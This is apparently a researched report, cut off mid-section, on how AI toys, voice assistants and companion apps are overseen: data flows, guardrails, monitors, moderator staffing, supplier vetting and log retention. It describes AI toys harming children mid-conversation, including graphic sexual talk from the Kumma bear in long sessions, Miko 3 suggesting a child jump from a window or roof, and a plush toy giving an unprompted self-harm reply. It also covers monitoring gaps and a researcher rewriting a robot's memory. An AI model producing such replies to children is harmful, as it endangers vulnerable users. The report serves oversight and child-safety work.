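# Oversight of consumer AI products whose outputs no person reviews

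## How these products generate speech and who receives a copy

AI toys, voice assistants and companion apps are consumer products that hold conversations. An AI toy is usually a stuffed animal or small robot with a microphone, a speaker and an internet connection. A voice assistant answers spoken requests, typically through a smart speaker or phone. A companion app presents a character that plays a friend, partner or confidant, mostly in text. In newer products, a large language model writes the replies. This is a program that has learned patterns from huge amounts of text and generates a new answer to whatever the user says. The answer arrives within moments, and normally no employee of any company sees it first. Oversight means finding out what such a product says to people and stepping in when it does harm.

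Many children already use these products. *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, reports the results of a 2026 survey of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17. Of these children, 79% had used an AI assistant or companion, and two thirds had done so in the previous four weeks. Use of companions was much lower, at 8%, or around 200,000 Australian children. The survey excluded children under 10, but some makers sell AI toys for children as young as three.

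An output is anything the product says, writes or shows in reply. The product maker is the company that sells the toy, speaker or app. The model supplier is the company whose language model generates the replies, and is often a different firm.

### One sentence, from microphone to speaker

For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report for the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four AI toys and got three to work. Those three differed in when their microphones record. FoloToy's bear, Kumma, records only while the child holds down a button in its paw. The robot Miko 3 starts recording after a wake word and continues for ten seconds after the child stops talking. Curio's stuffed rocket, Grok, records everything around it for as long as it is on, and it surprised the testers by breaking into a nearby conversation. So even the first copy of a child's speech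 may include the voice of a sibling or visiting friend who never spoke to the toy.

Next, software turns the sound into text, either on the maker's servers or at a firm that sells speech recognition. Curio says it keeps no audio and deletes each recording promptly after transcribing it. It also says it uses an outside speech-to-text service, so Murray and colleagues infer that the recording probably leaves the toy before it is deleted. Miko's privacy policy allows the company to send recordings to its servers and use the transcripts to improve its voice recognition.

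The transcript can also be wrong. Miko 3 sometimes misheard "Hey Miko" as "CS GO", a shooting game for players 17 and over, and replied with facts about the game. Every later step works from the transcript, so a reviewer with nothing else would see a small child asking about a shooting game.

The text then becomes part of a longer document, the prompt, which starts with the maker's standing instructions (the system prompt). These set the character's tone and limits. Next may come facts about the child and part of the earlier conversation, which the model needs for its answers to follow on from one another. *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026) describes a research system that sends the model the twelve most recent messages, or six exchanges, plus a running summary of whatever came before.

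Commercial toys can send much more. Thacker (2026), in *Hacking An AI Children's Toy*, describes getting into the administration site of the toy maker Bondu with an ordinary Google account. The site held each child's name, birth date, likes and dislikes, along with the names of relatives and the parents' goals for the child. The toy's prompt drew on that profile and on past conversations, so a child's question can be sent with personal details about the child.

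The prompt goes to the model supplier. Bondu used OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini, and Kumma used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. Curio's privacy policy lists the companies that may collect or keep a child's personal information: OpenAI, Perplexity AI, Azure Cognitive Services and Kids Web Services.

How long a supplier keeps the data depends on its terms. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026), a study that sent recordings of children to Gemini and OpenAI, reports terms that rule out training on the audio and allow retention only for detecting abuse, so a supplier may still hold a copy. The study also reports that a platform that had held its files had to clear them from its storage, a delivery cache and its backups, so one upload can produce several copies. OpenAI told Murray and colleagues that it monitors activity on its services for breaches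 of its policies, so the supplier may be running its own checks that the toy's buyer never sees.

The model's reply comes back as text, and a filter may check it before the toy speaks. The filter too can be another company's service. Murray and colleagues cite a Google case study that seems to imply that Gemini helps provide the safeguards on Miko's products. A company that runs the filter for the toy maker receives the text it checks, including blocked sentences that the child never hears.

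Last, a speech synthesiser turns the text into audio, which someone can also store. A letter to Miko from the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn (2026), which Senator Richard Blumenthal also signed, reports that staff captured the network traffic of a Miko 3 and found that anyone could download what appeared to be all of the toy's spoken replies. There were thousands of them, perhaps tens of thousands, going back to December 2025. The files held only the toy's side of each conversation, but the replies often included names and details of what the child had talked about, according to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Blackburn Demand Answers from Toy Maker*. Miko took the files down after the letter arrived.

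The product maker may keep a log, a stored record of a conversation and its settings. Curio says it stores transcripts for 90 days and shows them to parents in an app, so the words also appear on the parent's phone. Bondu held more than 50,000 transcripts, a figure that US senator Hassan (2026) cited in a letter to the company. Its audio recordings were deleted automatically after a set period. But the whole team had access, Thacker writes, because everyone shared customer support work.

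### Speakers, apps and models on the device

A voice assistant follows much the same route, sometimes with fewer companies involved. After detecting its wake word, the speaker sends audio to cloud servers for processing and storage. *Covert Surveillance in Smart Devices* (2025) describes this as typical of smart devices and adds that users often do not know where the data goes or how long it stays there. A large company can run the speech recognition, the model and the voice, in which case the product maker is also the model supplier. The replies used to come from fairly bounded systems, but *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies are now building large language models into voice assistants, which gives the assistants the same open-ended output as the toys.

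A text-only companion app needs no microphone, speech recognition or synthetic voice, but the web page or app around the conversation can add other kinds of recipients. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) measured the traffic of 20 AI chatbots, including Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, and counted 47 outside companies that the chatbots contacted during normal chats. Of the 178 pairings of a chatbot with an outside web domain, 73 involved advertising, the largest share. Three chatbots contacted no outside companies. Contact with an advertiser's server does not prove that the advertiser received the conversation, so these contacts are best treated as places to check. The count also misses some traffic, such as analytics data that Copilot sent through one of Microsoft's own addresses, where it does not look like third-party traffic.

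Fewer companies receive the data when the maker runs the model itself. The research system in *If My Toy Could Talk* used a small open model, a three-billion-parameter version of Llama, which the team hosted itself, so no outside model supplier received the prompts. But the system used the web browser for speech recognition, and some browsers send the audio to their maker's servers.

A toy that ran the speech recognition, the model and the voice on its own hardware would not need to send data anywhere. This would protect privacy about as well as any design could, but it would make oversight harder, because unless the toy stored or uploaded a log, only the people in the room could know what it had said.

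### Scripted dolls and generative toys

Mattel's Hello Barbie, which went on sale in November 2015, worked in a similar way. The child held down the doll's belt buckle and spoke, and the doll sent the recording over Wi-Fi to the servers of Mattel's partner, ToyTalk. Software turned the recording into text, and a reply came back in less than a second. Copies were also kept, though Mattel's *Hello Barbie Instruction Manual* (2015) promised parents that they could delete recorded conversations at any time. Australian National University's *Hello Barbie, hello hackers* noted that ToyTalk would share recordings with unnamed "vendors, consultants, and other service providers".

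The doll differed from today's toys in that writers at ToyTalk and Mattel composed all 8,000 of its lines, and the software only chose among them. The writers prepared for nearly 200 answers to a question about favourite music, and they supplied an all-purpose line such as "Really? No way!" for anything they had not foreseen.

Vlahos (2015), in *Barbie Wants to Get to Know Your Child*, watched Mattel staff review part of the script for Hello Barbie. A marketing manager objected to "You're beautiful" as the doll's first words to a girl in one game. A lawyer worried that an award for cleaning up bugs would encourage children to squash them. A colleague ruled out the word "cockroach" in line 176. Everyone in the room remembered Teen Talk Barbie, the 1992 doll that said "Math class is tough". Mattel had to apologise and delete that line from the chip. Outsiders could also read Hello Barbie's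 lines. On launch day, Reese (2015), in *Wi-Fi-enabled 'Hello Barbie' records conversations with kids*, pointed readers to more than 260 pages of them. At ten seconds a line, one person could read the whole script in about 22 hours.

Reading the script did not catch every problem, since a harmless line can still come at the wrong moment. In a play session before the launch, a seven-year-old complained that her sister had helped with her project and then destroyed it. The doll replied, "Oh, yeah, tell me more!" But Mattel could find such mismatches by testing the doll with a few children, and the potential harm was limited because the doll could say only the 8,000 lines that somebody had approved.

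A generative toy has no fixed script. Murray and colleagues got different answers to the same question on different occasions, which is normal because most of these models choose their words with some randomness. The earlier conversation also affects the answer. If a child had only 100 things to say at each turn, six turns would allow a trillion different sequences, of which testers might try a few thousand. Randomness in the replies and differences between children's profiles add further variation.

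Testing before sale is still worth doing because it can find gross faults, but it cannot check as much as a script review did. Short tests in particular are weak evidence of how a product behaves during long play. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in longer exchanges. Kumma tried to change the subject when testers raised adult topics briefly, but discussed sex in graphic detail in conversations of up to an hour. The product may also change after testing. Kumma's owners, for example, could switch it to a different model through a web page.

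Hello Barbie's lines were written months before any child heard them, but a generative toy produces each sentence during the conversation. Anyone who wants to check that sentence has to do so in the moment before the toy speaks, or afterwards from a record.

### Why nobody reads everything

Suppose users of a hypothetical product hold 200,000 conversations a day, and one in 10,000, or 20 a day, is harmful. To find those 20 by reading every conversation, at five minutes each, reviewers would need a million minutes, or about 16,700 hours, every day. That is about 2,080 eight-hour shifts. Because people also use the product at weekends, the maker would need around 2,900 full-time reviewers working five days a week.

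The company has enough staff to read 200 of the product's 200,000 daily conversations, or one in a thousand. This takes slightly more than two full shifts. Even at one minute per conversation, reading them all would take more than 400 shifts a day. At the current pace, a company that could afford to read them all would have to employ thousands of strangers to read what children say in their bedrooms.

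### Blocking, recording, scoring and reading

A company that says it "monitors" its product may mean any of several things, and it matters a great deal which.

A guardrail is any measure that aims to stop a harmful output before the user receives it, such as instructions to the model or a blocking filter. Miko's app, for instance, lets parents bar up to 15 words or phrases from conversation. A guardrail can work or fail without anyone at the company learning of it.

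A company that says it monitors conversations may mean only that it keeps a log, which protects nobody until someone uses it. Bondu had 50,000 transcripts, and Hassan still had to ask how the company monitored them and whether it looked for signs of violence or abuse against children.

Or the company may run an automated monitor, which is software that scores inputs, outputs or whole conversations for signs of harm. When the score is high enough, the monitor flags the conversation as possibly harmful. The same software is called a guardrail if it runs before the reply goes out and can stop it. A monitor only flags the conversation after the child has heard the reply.

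Finally, people may read some of the conversations. In sampled review, they read a chosen fraction of the logged ones, such as the 200 a day at the invented product. A maker can have one of these measures and lack the rest. eSafety found that some companion apps had no dedicated moderation staff and also left some of their models' inputs and outputs unchecked.

Some of these measures depend on logging. Reviewers can read only what was logged, and a monitor that scores whole conversations needs them stored in full, at least temporarily. A guardrail can run without a log, so a toy maker that deletes every transcript immediately can still block bad replies. But if a parent calls about something the toy said last week, the company will have no record to check.

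## Finding out who checks a product's outputs

To find out whether anyone would notice if a toy started giving dangerous advice, it is better for a parent or safety manager to write down what each company does than to rely on what the companies say about each other. Even if nobody would notice, the toy maker could truthfully say that its model supplier has safeguards, and the supplier that developers are responsible for what they build.

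### Five questions for each party

Start by listing everyone who handles the conversation, following a sentence from the microphone to the speaker. The list should include the product maker, the speech recognition service, the model supplier, any company that runs a filter, and parents if they have an app. The privacy policy is usually the quickest place to find names, though it may be out of date. Then ask the same questions about each party:

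1. What can it see? A speech recognition service receives the child's voice but may never receive the toy's answer.
2. What software checks the conversation, and does it check the product's replies as well as the user's words?
3. Who reads the flags? The answer should be a person or a job title. "Our team" is not enough.
4. How many people do this work, and for how much of their time?
5. What evidence supports each answer?

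People tend to skip the last question, but the example of the toy maker Miko shows why it matters. In December 2025 two US senators asked six toy makers what safeguards they had, according to the Office of Senator Blackburn's *Blackburn & Blumenthal Press Toy Makers on AI-Powered Toys* (2025). Miko's reply promised data minimisation, the practice of collecting and keeping no more data than necessary. The Office of Senator Blumenthal reports that the senators' staff used the company's answers as the starting point for their own test of a Miko 3 and found that anyone on the internet could access the toy's spoken replies. Miko may have believed what it wrote, but someone who read only its letter would have had a false impression of how well it protected data.

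Each answer on the map needs a note of its source. A marketing claim is weak evidence. A statement to a regulator with legal powers is stronger, because a false one can bring penalties, and records and tests are stronger still. For example, someone inside the company can ask for the last ten flags, with the time each one arrived and the name of the person who opened it. If nobody can produce these records, probably nobody reads the flags.

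Where there is no evidence, write "unknown" and not "none". A company that has published nothing about its reviewers may still employ some.

### The map for one toy

Curio's talking rocket, Grok, is a good test case because its privacy policy names four other companies that may receive a child's personal information. One of the names listed, Azure Cognitive Services, is a set of Microsoft AI services that includes speech recognition, so it may turn the child's speech into text.

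Little is public about the checks themselves. Testers from U.S. PIRG Education Fund (PIRG) could tell from the toys' answers that the makers had put some guardrails in place, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. OpenAI told PIRG that it runs classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless, to help ensure its services do not harm minors. Landymore quotes this statement in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*. It covers every developer who uses OpenAI's models, not only Curio.

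| Party | What it can see | Software that checks | Who reads flags, and how many people | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | Transcripts in the app, for 90 days | None known | The parent, who has to open the app and read | Curio's statements |
| Curio | The recording until deletion, then the transcript | Some guardrails; any monitor unknown | Unknown | Curio's statements; PIRG's tests |
| Speech-to-text service, possibly Azure | The recording, including other voices in the room | Unknown | Unknown | Inference from Curio's policy |
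| OpenAI | Probably the prompt and the reply | Classifiers | Unknown | Curio's policy; OpenAI's statement to PIRG |
| Perplexity AI | Personal information, kind unspecified | Unknown | Unknown | Curio's policy |
| Kids Web Services | Personal information, kind unspecified | Unknown | Unknown | Curio's policy |

The parent is the only person on this map who certainly can read what the toy said, and might do so. The number of staff is unknown for every company. Curio may have reviewers, but a school or shop considering buying the toy has no grounds for assuming that it does. The next step would be to send Curio the five questions and record any answers as the company's own account.

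### What four companion apps had to disclose

Companies seldom volunteer information about who checks their products' outputs. The most detailed answers available come from eSafety, which can order a service to explain how it protects users. On 16 October 2025 it ordered the companies behind four companion apps (Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI) to describe their practices from July to September 2025. It published its findings in March 2026.

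Some of eSafety's questions were about "trust and safety" staff, the industry's name for people who deal with harmful content and abuse. Others were about the software that checks what users write and what the product outputs. The questions covered child sexual abuse, self-harm and pornography (including sexually explicit chats with children).

| App | Trust and safety staff | Checks on inputs | Checks on outputs |
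|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 37, including 16 moderators | All models | All relevant models |
| Chai | 6.5 | None on 22% of models | None on one model, which an outside company hosted |
| Nomi | None dedicated, out of 7 staff | None on 33% of models for new child abuse material, or on 50% for self-harm and pornography | None on 50% of models for new child abuse material; conflicting figures for the rest |
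| Chub AI | None dedicated | A keyword list for new child abuse material, on 56% of models; nothing for self-harm or pornography | None |

Even the largest of these teams, Character.AI's, was small. It had 16 moderators, 11 of them contractors. The other 21 trust and safety staff were five engineers, who spent at least half their time on this work, and 16 people in other roles. If all 16 moderators only read conversations, five days a week and at five minutes per conversation, together they would average about 1,100 a day. At the invented product with 200,000 daily conversations, that would be roughly one in 180. Real moderators also handle user reports, so they would read fewer.

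Chai's 6.5 staff included engineers who spent up to 40% of their time on safety. Nomi said its seven employees spent time on safety, although none had it as a dedicated job. That is reasonable for a company of seven, but it means no one is responsible for checking the flags when everyone is busy with other work.

The percentages of models are hard to interpret because eSafety withheld the totals. Chai's figures fit a total of nine models, including six of types that eSafety did not expect to have output checks, such as models that only convert text to audio. That would leave three whose outputs needed checking. Chai hosted two of these itself and used a scoring model to prevent harmful outputs. The third was Chai's own proprietary model, but an outside partner ran it and handled its safety measures. Chai said the partner blocked harmful outputs by checking inputs. The partner did not check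 the outputs themselves, so a harmful reply to an innocent message could get past its checks.

eSafety reports Nomi's figures in two contradictory ways. The text of its findings says that 17% of Nomi's models had no output checks for self-harm and 33% had none for pornography. The description of the accompanying chart gives those percentages as the shares of models that had checks, which would leave 83% and 67% without them. The percentages fit a total of six models, so either one or five had no output checks for self-harm. Both versions support the finding that some of Nomi's models lacked these output checks. eSafety also states in the text that Nomi's main proprietary model had no check for pornography on either inputs or outputs.

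Chub AI relied on choosing models it thought were less likely to generate adult content, and had no way to find out whether they were.

### Whether the checks worked, and who saw the results

A company can run software on every model and still not know how much harm the software misses. eSafety asked for the error rate of each tool. Chub AI had none. Nomi said it had figures for some of its tools more than a year earlier but no longer recorded them. Chai rated its tools' error rates as high, medium or low. Character.AI said it measured prevalence (the share of conversations that are harmful), precision (the share of flagged conversations that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful conversations that the software flags) instead of using a single error rate. These are the right measures, but the published findings do not include the results.

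When asked what happened after a flag, the companies mostly described automatic responses. For instance, when Chai's software flagged a user's message as inappropriate, a different model took over and declined to continue. This may protect the user at that moment without anyone at Chai learning of the message. Nomi said it captured the details of certain image requests for review in future red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Somebody might then read the request, but perhaps long after it was made. The findings do not include how many flags a person opened for any of the four apps.

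eSafety did not test any of these claims. The companies had reason to answer carefully, and it seems unlikely that a company would falsely admit to having no safety staff, so the unflattering answers are the most credible. Character.AI's claim to check all its models deserves somewhat less confidence. Nor are four apps a sample of the industry. eSafety chose services that were popular with Australian children and said that receiving a notice did not imply special concern about a company.

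Some practices have changed since then. Chub AI withdrew from Australia. In early 2026 Character.AI introduced age checks for Australian users and removed its chat function for under-18s there. It was also working on software to detect distress in a conversation. Chai stopped offering free access in Australia, began redirecting certain harmful prompts as they arrived, and upgraded its system for user reports. Nomi improved its detection of child abuse and self-harm material and, according to eSafety's announcement of the findings, committed to further age checks. None of these changes involves hiring moderators or extends output checks to the model that Chai's partner hosted. Anyone mapping these apps today should start from the 2025 answers and check whether they still hold.

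### How duties fall between supplier and maker

According to eSafety, a company that builds its service on someone else's model may not know the model's training data, but it can still filter users' inputs and the model's outputs, and it remains responsible for doing so. This applies to most of the four apps. Two thirds of Nomi's models were unmodified commercial models, and all of Chub AI's came from the online community that shares adapted models.

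The suppliers agree that the maker is responsible. OpenAI has said that toy companies using its models must "keep minors safe" and make sure that children do not encounter graphic self-harm, sexual or violent content, Landymore writes. Anthropic requires developers to use age-appropriate guardrails and to tell people that they are talking to an AI, according to *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, NBC News Clone's rewritten copy of an NBC News report. Google's terms prohibit products aimed at or likely to be used by anyone under 18. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot (unrelated to Curio's rocket), excludes children under 13 in its consumer terms but not in its business terms.

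Giving the maker most of the work makes practical sense. It knows that the user is a small child, it can hold the whole history of conversations, and it can contact the parents. The supplier receives text from a developer's account. It may not know that a teddy bear will speak the reply unless the developer has said so or the prompt makes it obvious. It also can't see whether a filter later replaced the reply.

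The supplier has far more money and staff than a small toy company. It can see traffic from all of its developers, so it could notice a pattern that affects several toys at once, and it can cut off a developer's access. An account of who checks the outputs should therefore include the supplier, even though its terms put the duty on the maker. It would help a maker to ask which harms the supplier's software checks for and whether the supplier will report any it finds, since the maker gains very little from a check if it never hears about the problems found.

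A supplier's ban on children's products can make matters worse if toy companies ignore it. The supplier officially has no child users, so it has little reason to build checks for such products. PIRG found five toys whose sellers claimed to use Google's models.

### Signing up as a toy company

In March 2026 PIRG published a test of how much suppliers learn about their developers. Its researchers applied for developer access at OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic. According to da Costa, in *20+ "Kids" Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, they used the name "PIRG AI Toy Inc.", which suggested to the suppliers that the product was an AI toy.

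According to PIRG, four of the five companies (OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI) asked "no substantive vetting questions" and wanted only basic information such as an email address and a credit card number. Anthropic asked how the applicants planned to use its models and whether their product was for minors. The researchers then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear for children on Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's platforms, taking less than 15 minutes on each. Anthropic did not prevent the test either, even though it had asked about minors.

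Organisations that sign up with Anthropic must agree to additional warnings about products for under-18s, but NBC News found that the warnings did not appear when a developer registered as an individual.

The test shows how little a developer has to disclose before starting. PIRG did not test what would happen if it sold a thousand bears and sent a thousand children's conversations through its account, when a supplier might detect the product from its traffic. Most leading AI companies monitor developers' requests and reserve the right to ban developers who break the rules.

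The public record gives some reason to doubt how well monitoring by a model's provider works. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) reports that OpenAI suspended FoloToy, the maker of the Kumma bear, after PIRG published its conversations with the toy. OpenAI may have flagged some of Kumma's conversations earlier, but there is no public sign that it acted on them.

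Even the supplier's name can be uncertain. FoloToy later claimed to offer OpenAI's GPT-5.1, but OpenAI told PIRG that the company's access was still revoked. According to Landymore, the claim may be false, FoloToy may have opened another account under a different name, or it may be running one of OpenAI's freely downloadable models. In the last case, OpenAI would have no conversations to check, because a company can run a downloaded model without sending any to the supplier. PIRG found more than 20 toys whose sellers claimed to use OpenAI's models, but some misspelled the product names and some claimed to use both OpenAI's and Google's.

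Recording a toy's internet traffic at home often will not settle the question. If the toy sends everything to its maker's server, and that server contacts the supplier, the recording shows only the maker's address. The best evidence would be a contract or a bill from the supplier, which a buyer for a large retailer could reasonably ask to see.

### A toy with no traceable maker

Sometimes it isn't possible to find out who made a product. In November 2026 the BBC reported that a plush toy for children as young as three had answered a question about the word "sexual" with advice for someone in a suicidal crisis. The toy, called Doubao, was on sale in the UK as My Baby Bunny for £75. The BBC asked the website that sold it, people in the industry and companies it thought might be the maker, but could not find out who made the toy, so it had no one to ask for an explanation (Stan, 2026, *AI teddy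 for three-year-olds gave unprompted self-harm reply, BBC finds*).

Someone presumably pays for the server that runs a talking toy and could be reading every conversation a child has with it, but a parent with a complaint can only send it to the shop. The sensible rule for a retailer is to refuse any talking toy whose seller cannot name the company that operates it and a person there who handles safety reports. This rule might remove many products. Mortimer (2026), in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny*, reports at least 28 AI chatbot toys on sale in the UK with no evidence of safety testing.

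### Is it true that no person reviews the outputs?

Nobody approves the replies before they go out, but someone reads at least some of them afterwards in more products than people may assume.

Chub AI comes closest to being a product whose outputs no person reviews. During the period eSafety examined, it had no dedicated safety staff and no software checking its outputs. But it confirmed breaches that outside flaggers had reported, so somebody there probably looked at some material. Nomi's employees spent some time on safety, but what they read is unknown.

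The claim that no person reviews the outputs is probably false for Character.AI and Chai. Both employed moderators, although the moderators may have read only what users reported. Bondu's staff could also open children's transcripts, but reading a transcript to fix a customer's problem is different from looking for harm, and a company should not count it as oversight.

For most AI toys, nobody outside the companies knows who checks the outputs. In January 2026, 67 organisations and 42 individuals asked the six toy makers that senators had questioned to publish their answers, according to Fairplay's *100+ Experts and Organizations Urge Transparency from AI Toy Companies* (2026). R.J. Cross, who oversaw PIRG's toy investigations, said at the time that outsiders had "practically no idea" how companies tested the toys or what guardrails they used.

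An American inquiry could fill some of these gaps. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, announced that it had ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI to describe their companion chatbots. It used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Its questions included how the companies process what users write and how they measure, test and monitor for negative effects, according to Tech Policy Press' *FTC opens inquiry into AI chatbots and their impact on children*.

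More than a year later, neither the companies' replies nor a report on them appears to be public. The FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents in October 2026 (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*), but that is a separate investigation. No toy maker received the 2025 orders. In a March 2026 letter, two senators backed the inquiry and asked the agency to act on AI toys as well (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). If the FTC publishes the replies, they may show what Alphabet and OpenAI check when another company puts their models in a toy, but they would not cover the toy company's own staff and monitors.

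## Choosing what to log and how to protect it

How much a reviewer can find out about a bad reply depends on what the company stored with it. When the American non-profit Common Sense Media tested three AI toys, a tester whose account gave an age of 8 talked about jumping off a bunk bed and then asked the robot Miko 3 where else to jump from. It replied, "You could try a tree, a bench, your roof, or a window" (*AI Risk Assessment*, 2026). Without the tester's side of the conversation, that could be a fine answer to a question about where to look for birds. The files that Miko left open to the public held only the toy's half of each conversation, so someone reading them could easily have missed an exchange like this one.

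### What each record should contain

| Field | What a reader cannot work out without it |
|---|---|
| Both sides of the conversation | Whether the reply was harmful, and what led to it |
| Date and time | Which conversation a parent means, and whether it came before or after a change to the product |
| Model and exact version | Whether a change of model caused the fault |
| Instructions in force, with the user's profile and stored memories | Whether the model ignored good instructions or followed bad ones |
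| Filter decisions, with any reply the filter blocked | Whether the filter passed the reply or never ran |
| Stated age | Whether the product had the wrong age or ignored the right one |
| Speech recogniser's text, with the audio or a confidence score | Whether the toy misheard the child or the model misunderstood |
| Button presses | Whether the user tried to stop the toy |

Another of Common Sense Media's exchanges shows the value of the last two fields. A tester said "Sits down next to you", and Miko 3 began talking about "Sit Next to Me", a song by Foster the People. Either the speech recogniser got the words wrong, or it got them right and the model took them for a song title. These faults need different repairs. An outsider can't tell which one occurred, but the recogniser's text would show it. Later the toy played an unrequested nursery rhyme. The tester pressed the stop button twice,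 and each time the toy recommended checking with a grown-up and went back to the song. A log of speech alone would omit the button presses, so the toy would seem to repeat itself for no reason.

The instructions matter most when someone has tampered with them. In a test by The Verge, a companion robot called Eiliko told a reporter that the Earth was flat and that the reporter's parents had died in a car accident. A security researcher, Sammy Azdoufal, had got into the systems of the robot's maker, Energize Lab, and rewritten the robot's memory, according to TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026). A reviewer with only the conversation might have assumed the model was badly broken and spent days investigating it.

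The system prompt takes little space to keep, because the maker can save each version once and log only the version number. The profile and memories differ between users, so the maker needs to save a separate copy of what the model received in each conversation. The maker should also record the exact model version that the supplier reports with each reply, because a supplier can update a model without changing its brand name.

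The log should also include the age the product was using at the time, since a parent may correct the profile later. Bondu's toy explained the origin of "420", a slang term for cannabis, to a tester whose account listed an age of 6. To find the cause, an engineer would need to know whether that age ever reached the model. An age in years is enough for this and reveals less than a birth date.

### Audio, text or excerpts

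Audio is the best evidence of what a child said, and it preserves what a transcript loses, such as crying. It is also more sensitive, because a voice can identify a child or anyone else in the room. Storage cost is a weak reason for deleting it. If the average conversation at the invented product includes two minutes of the user's speech, compressed to 24 kilobits per second, its audio takes up 360 kilobytes. At 200,000 conversations a day, 90 days of audio would take up about 6.5 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive.

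One reasonable compromise is to keep all audio for a few days, and to keep it longer only when there is a flag or a complaint. Once the audio is deleted, the reviewer has to rely on the confidence score, the recogniser's own estimate of how likely its text is to be right. The score is a poor substitute for the audio because it can be high even when the text is wrong.

Full transcripts are a better choice than flagged excerpts for any product that needs real oversight. A maker could store far less by keeping only the excerpts that its automated monitor flags, but it would lose the evidence of the monitor's mistakes. If the monitor at the invented product flagged 12 of the day's 20 harmful conversations, the other eight would not be stored, and nobody could discover that it had missed them. Short excerpts also leave out what led up to a bad reply, which is a serious loss in a product whose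 safeguards weaken over an hour of talk.

### On the toy or on a server

Many parents would rather AI toys kept no log. In a nationally representative poll by Common Sense Media, 42% of parents wanted the toys to save no data, 27% were comfortable with saved data if parents could view or delete it, and 19% were comfortable only if it stayed on the device.

A log on the toy itself would suit that last group. It would also limit the damage from a break-in at the company, if the company's servers could not fetch the logs. But the maker could not search across households, so it would learn of a fault affecting hundreds of children only through a few complaints that seemed unrelated, if at all. Parents could send in a conversation that worried them, but only if they knew about it, which is hard to rely on when the toy talks to a three-year-old alone in a bedroom.

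If the log is on a server, the maker can at least store families' identities separately from their transcripts. Each transcript has a random code in place of the family's name and account. A second database, which fewer people can open, links the codes to the families. Reviewers read the coded transcripts, and someone looks up the family only when there is a reason to contact them.

Energize Lab did roughly the opposite. Its service analysed conversations to build profiles of users' relationships and personalities. Azdoufal told The Verge that these profiles were stored alongside email addresses and a searchable database of conversations. One profile described a 52-year-old customer service worker who "currently feels isolated". Azdoufal searched for "suicide" and found passages from users asking about death.

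Separating children's identities from their transcripts has limits, because children say their own names and talk about their schools. Software can replace names with placeholders, but it will miss some and may remove a word that a reviewer needs. Transcripts in parents' apps may also be missing words, as Common Sense Media found, so an investigator should work from the company's copy.

### What 7 days loses and 90 days keeps

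Suppose that on 1 March the maker of the invented product introduces version 14 of the system prompt, which gives the character a more adventurous tone. On 3 March a six-year-old asks the toy where else she can jump from, and it suggests a window. On 12 March the maker moves to version 15 for an unrelated reason. The girl mentions the window to her father on 20 March. He writes to customer support, and on 24 March his message reaches someone who can investigate.

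A 7-day log now goes back only to 17 March, so the girl's conversation is gone, along with every other conversation under version 14. The investigator can ask the toy the same question, but version 15 gives a sensible answer. The company will probably conclude that the girl misunderstood or made it up.

A 90-day log goes back to late December, so the investigator can find the conversation and see that the filter passed the reply and that the prompt was version 14. The investigator can then run the question through version 14 a few dozen times to see whether the new tone caused the reply. Version 14 was in use for 11 days, or 2.2 million conversations. If the same failure happened once a day, a search for words like "jump" and "window" could find about ten more children, and the company could warn their parents.

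Keeping the log for 90 days means that a leak would expose 18 million conversations instead of 1.4 million. The 90-day period is also arbitrary, and it would be too short for a complaint in April about something the toy said on Christmas Day. A maker can set a better period by recording, for each complaint, how long ago the parent says the conversation took place, and then covering most of those delays plus the time an investigation takes. The law may impose a shorter limit for children's recordings.

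Under a fixed retention period, opening a complaint should stop the automatic deletion of the conversations it concerns, or the evidence may be lost during the investigation. When the maker deletes a transcript, it can still keep a short record of the date, versions, filter decisions and monitor scores, without any of the words. This record can show when a problem began.

Deletion also has to cover every copy of the data. The senators who wrote to Miko asked how it removed children's data from backups, logs and other companies' systems. The same question is worth asking any maker, because Common Sense Media found that deletion is often incomplete or impossible.

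### What toy companies keep

| Product | Conversations | Known or promised retention |
|---|---|---|
| Curio's toys, including Grem | Transcripts that parents can read | 90 days for transcripts; prompt deletion of audio |
| Bondu | Transcripts that parents can read | Automatic deletion of audio after a set period; no stated period for transcripts |
| Miko 3 | No transcripts for parents | Up to three years after last use for biometric data |
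| Eiliko | 13 million conversations on the maker's servers | A promise to delete voice recordings immediately |

These entries are hard to compare. Miko's three-year retention period applies to biometric data (measurements of the body, such as a voiceprint) and may not cover conversations. The Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn asked the company why it needed to keep such data for so long. Miko may also hold transcripts that it does not show to parents. Common Sense Media's testers had to record the robot themselves, and a parent who wanted proof of what it had said would have to do the same.

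Bliźniuk (2026), in *Ta zabawka może szpiegować wasze dzieci. Słodki robot nie dba o prywatność*, reports that Energize Lab's documents for Eiliko described voice recordings as encrypted and said the company deleted them as soon as it had processed them. But Azdoufal found conversations in plain text and some audio files at public web addresses. A company's staff can check whether it follows its stated retention period by searching the database for the oldest conversation.

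Voice assistants and companion apps may let each user choose how long to keep their history. The log will then have the most gaps for the users who care most about privacy, so a reviewer should not treat it as representative of all users.

### How strangers read Bondu's transcripts

The Bondu exposure came to light because a neighbour of the security researcher Joseph Thacker had ordered two of the toys and wanted to know if they were safe. Thacker's first impression was good, because the toy was expensive and its website had a safety page and mentioned two certifications. He asked a friend, Joel Margolis, to help examine the systems behind the app.

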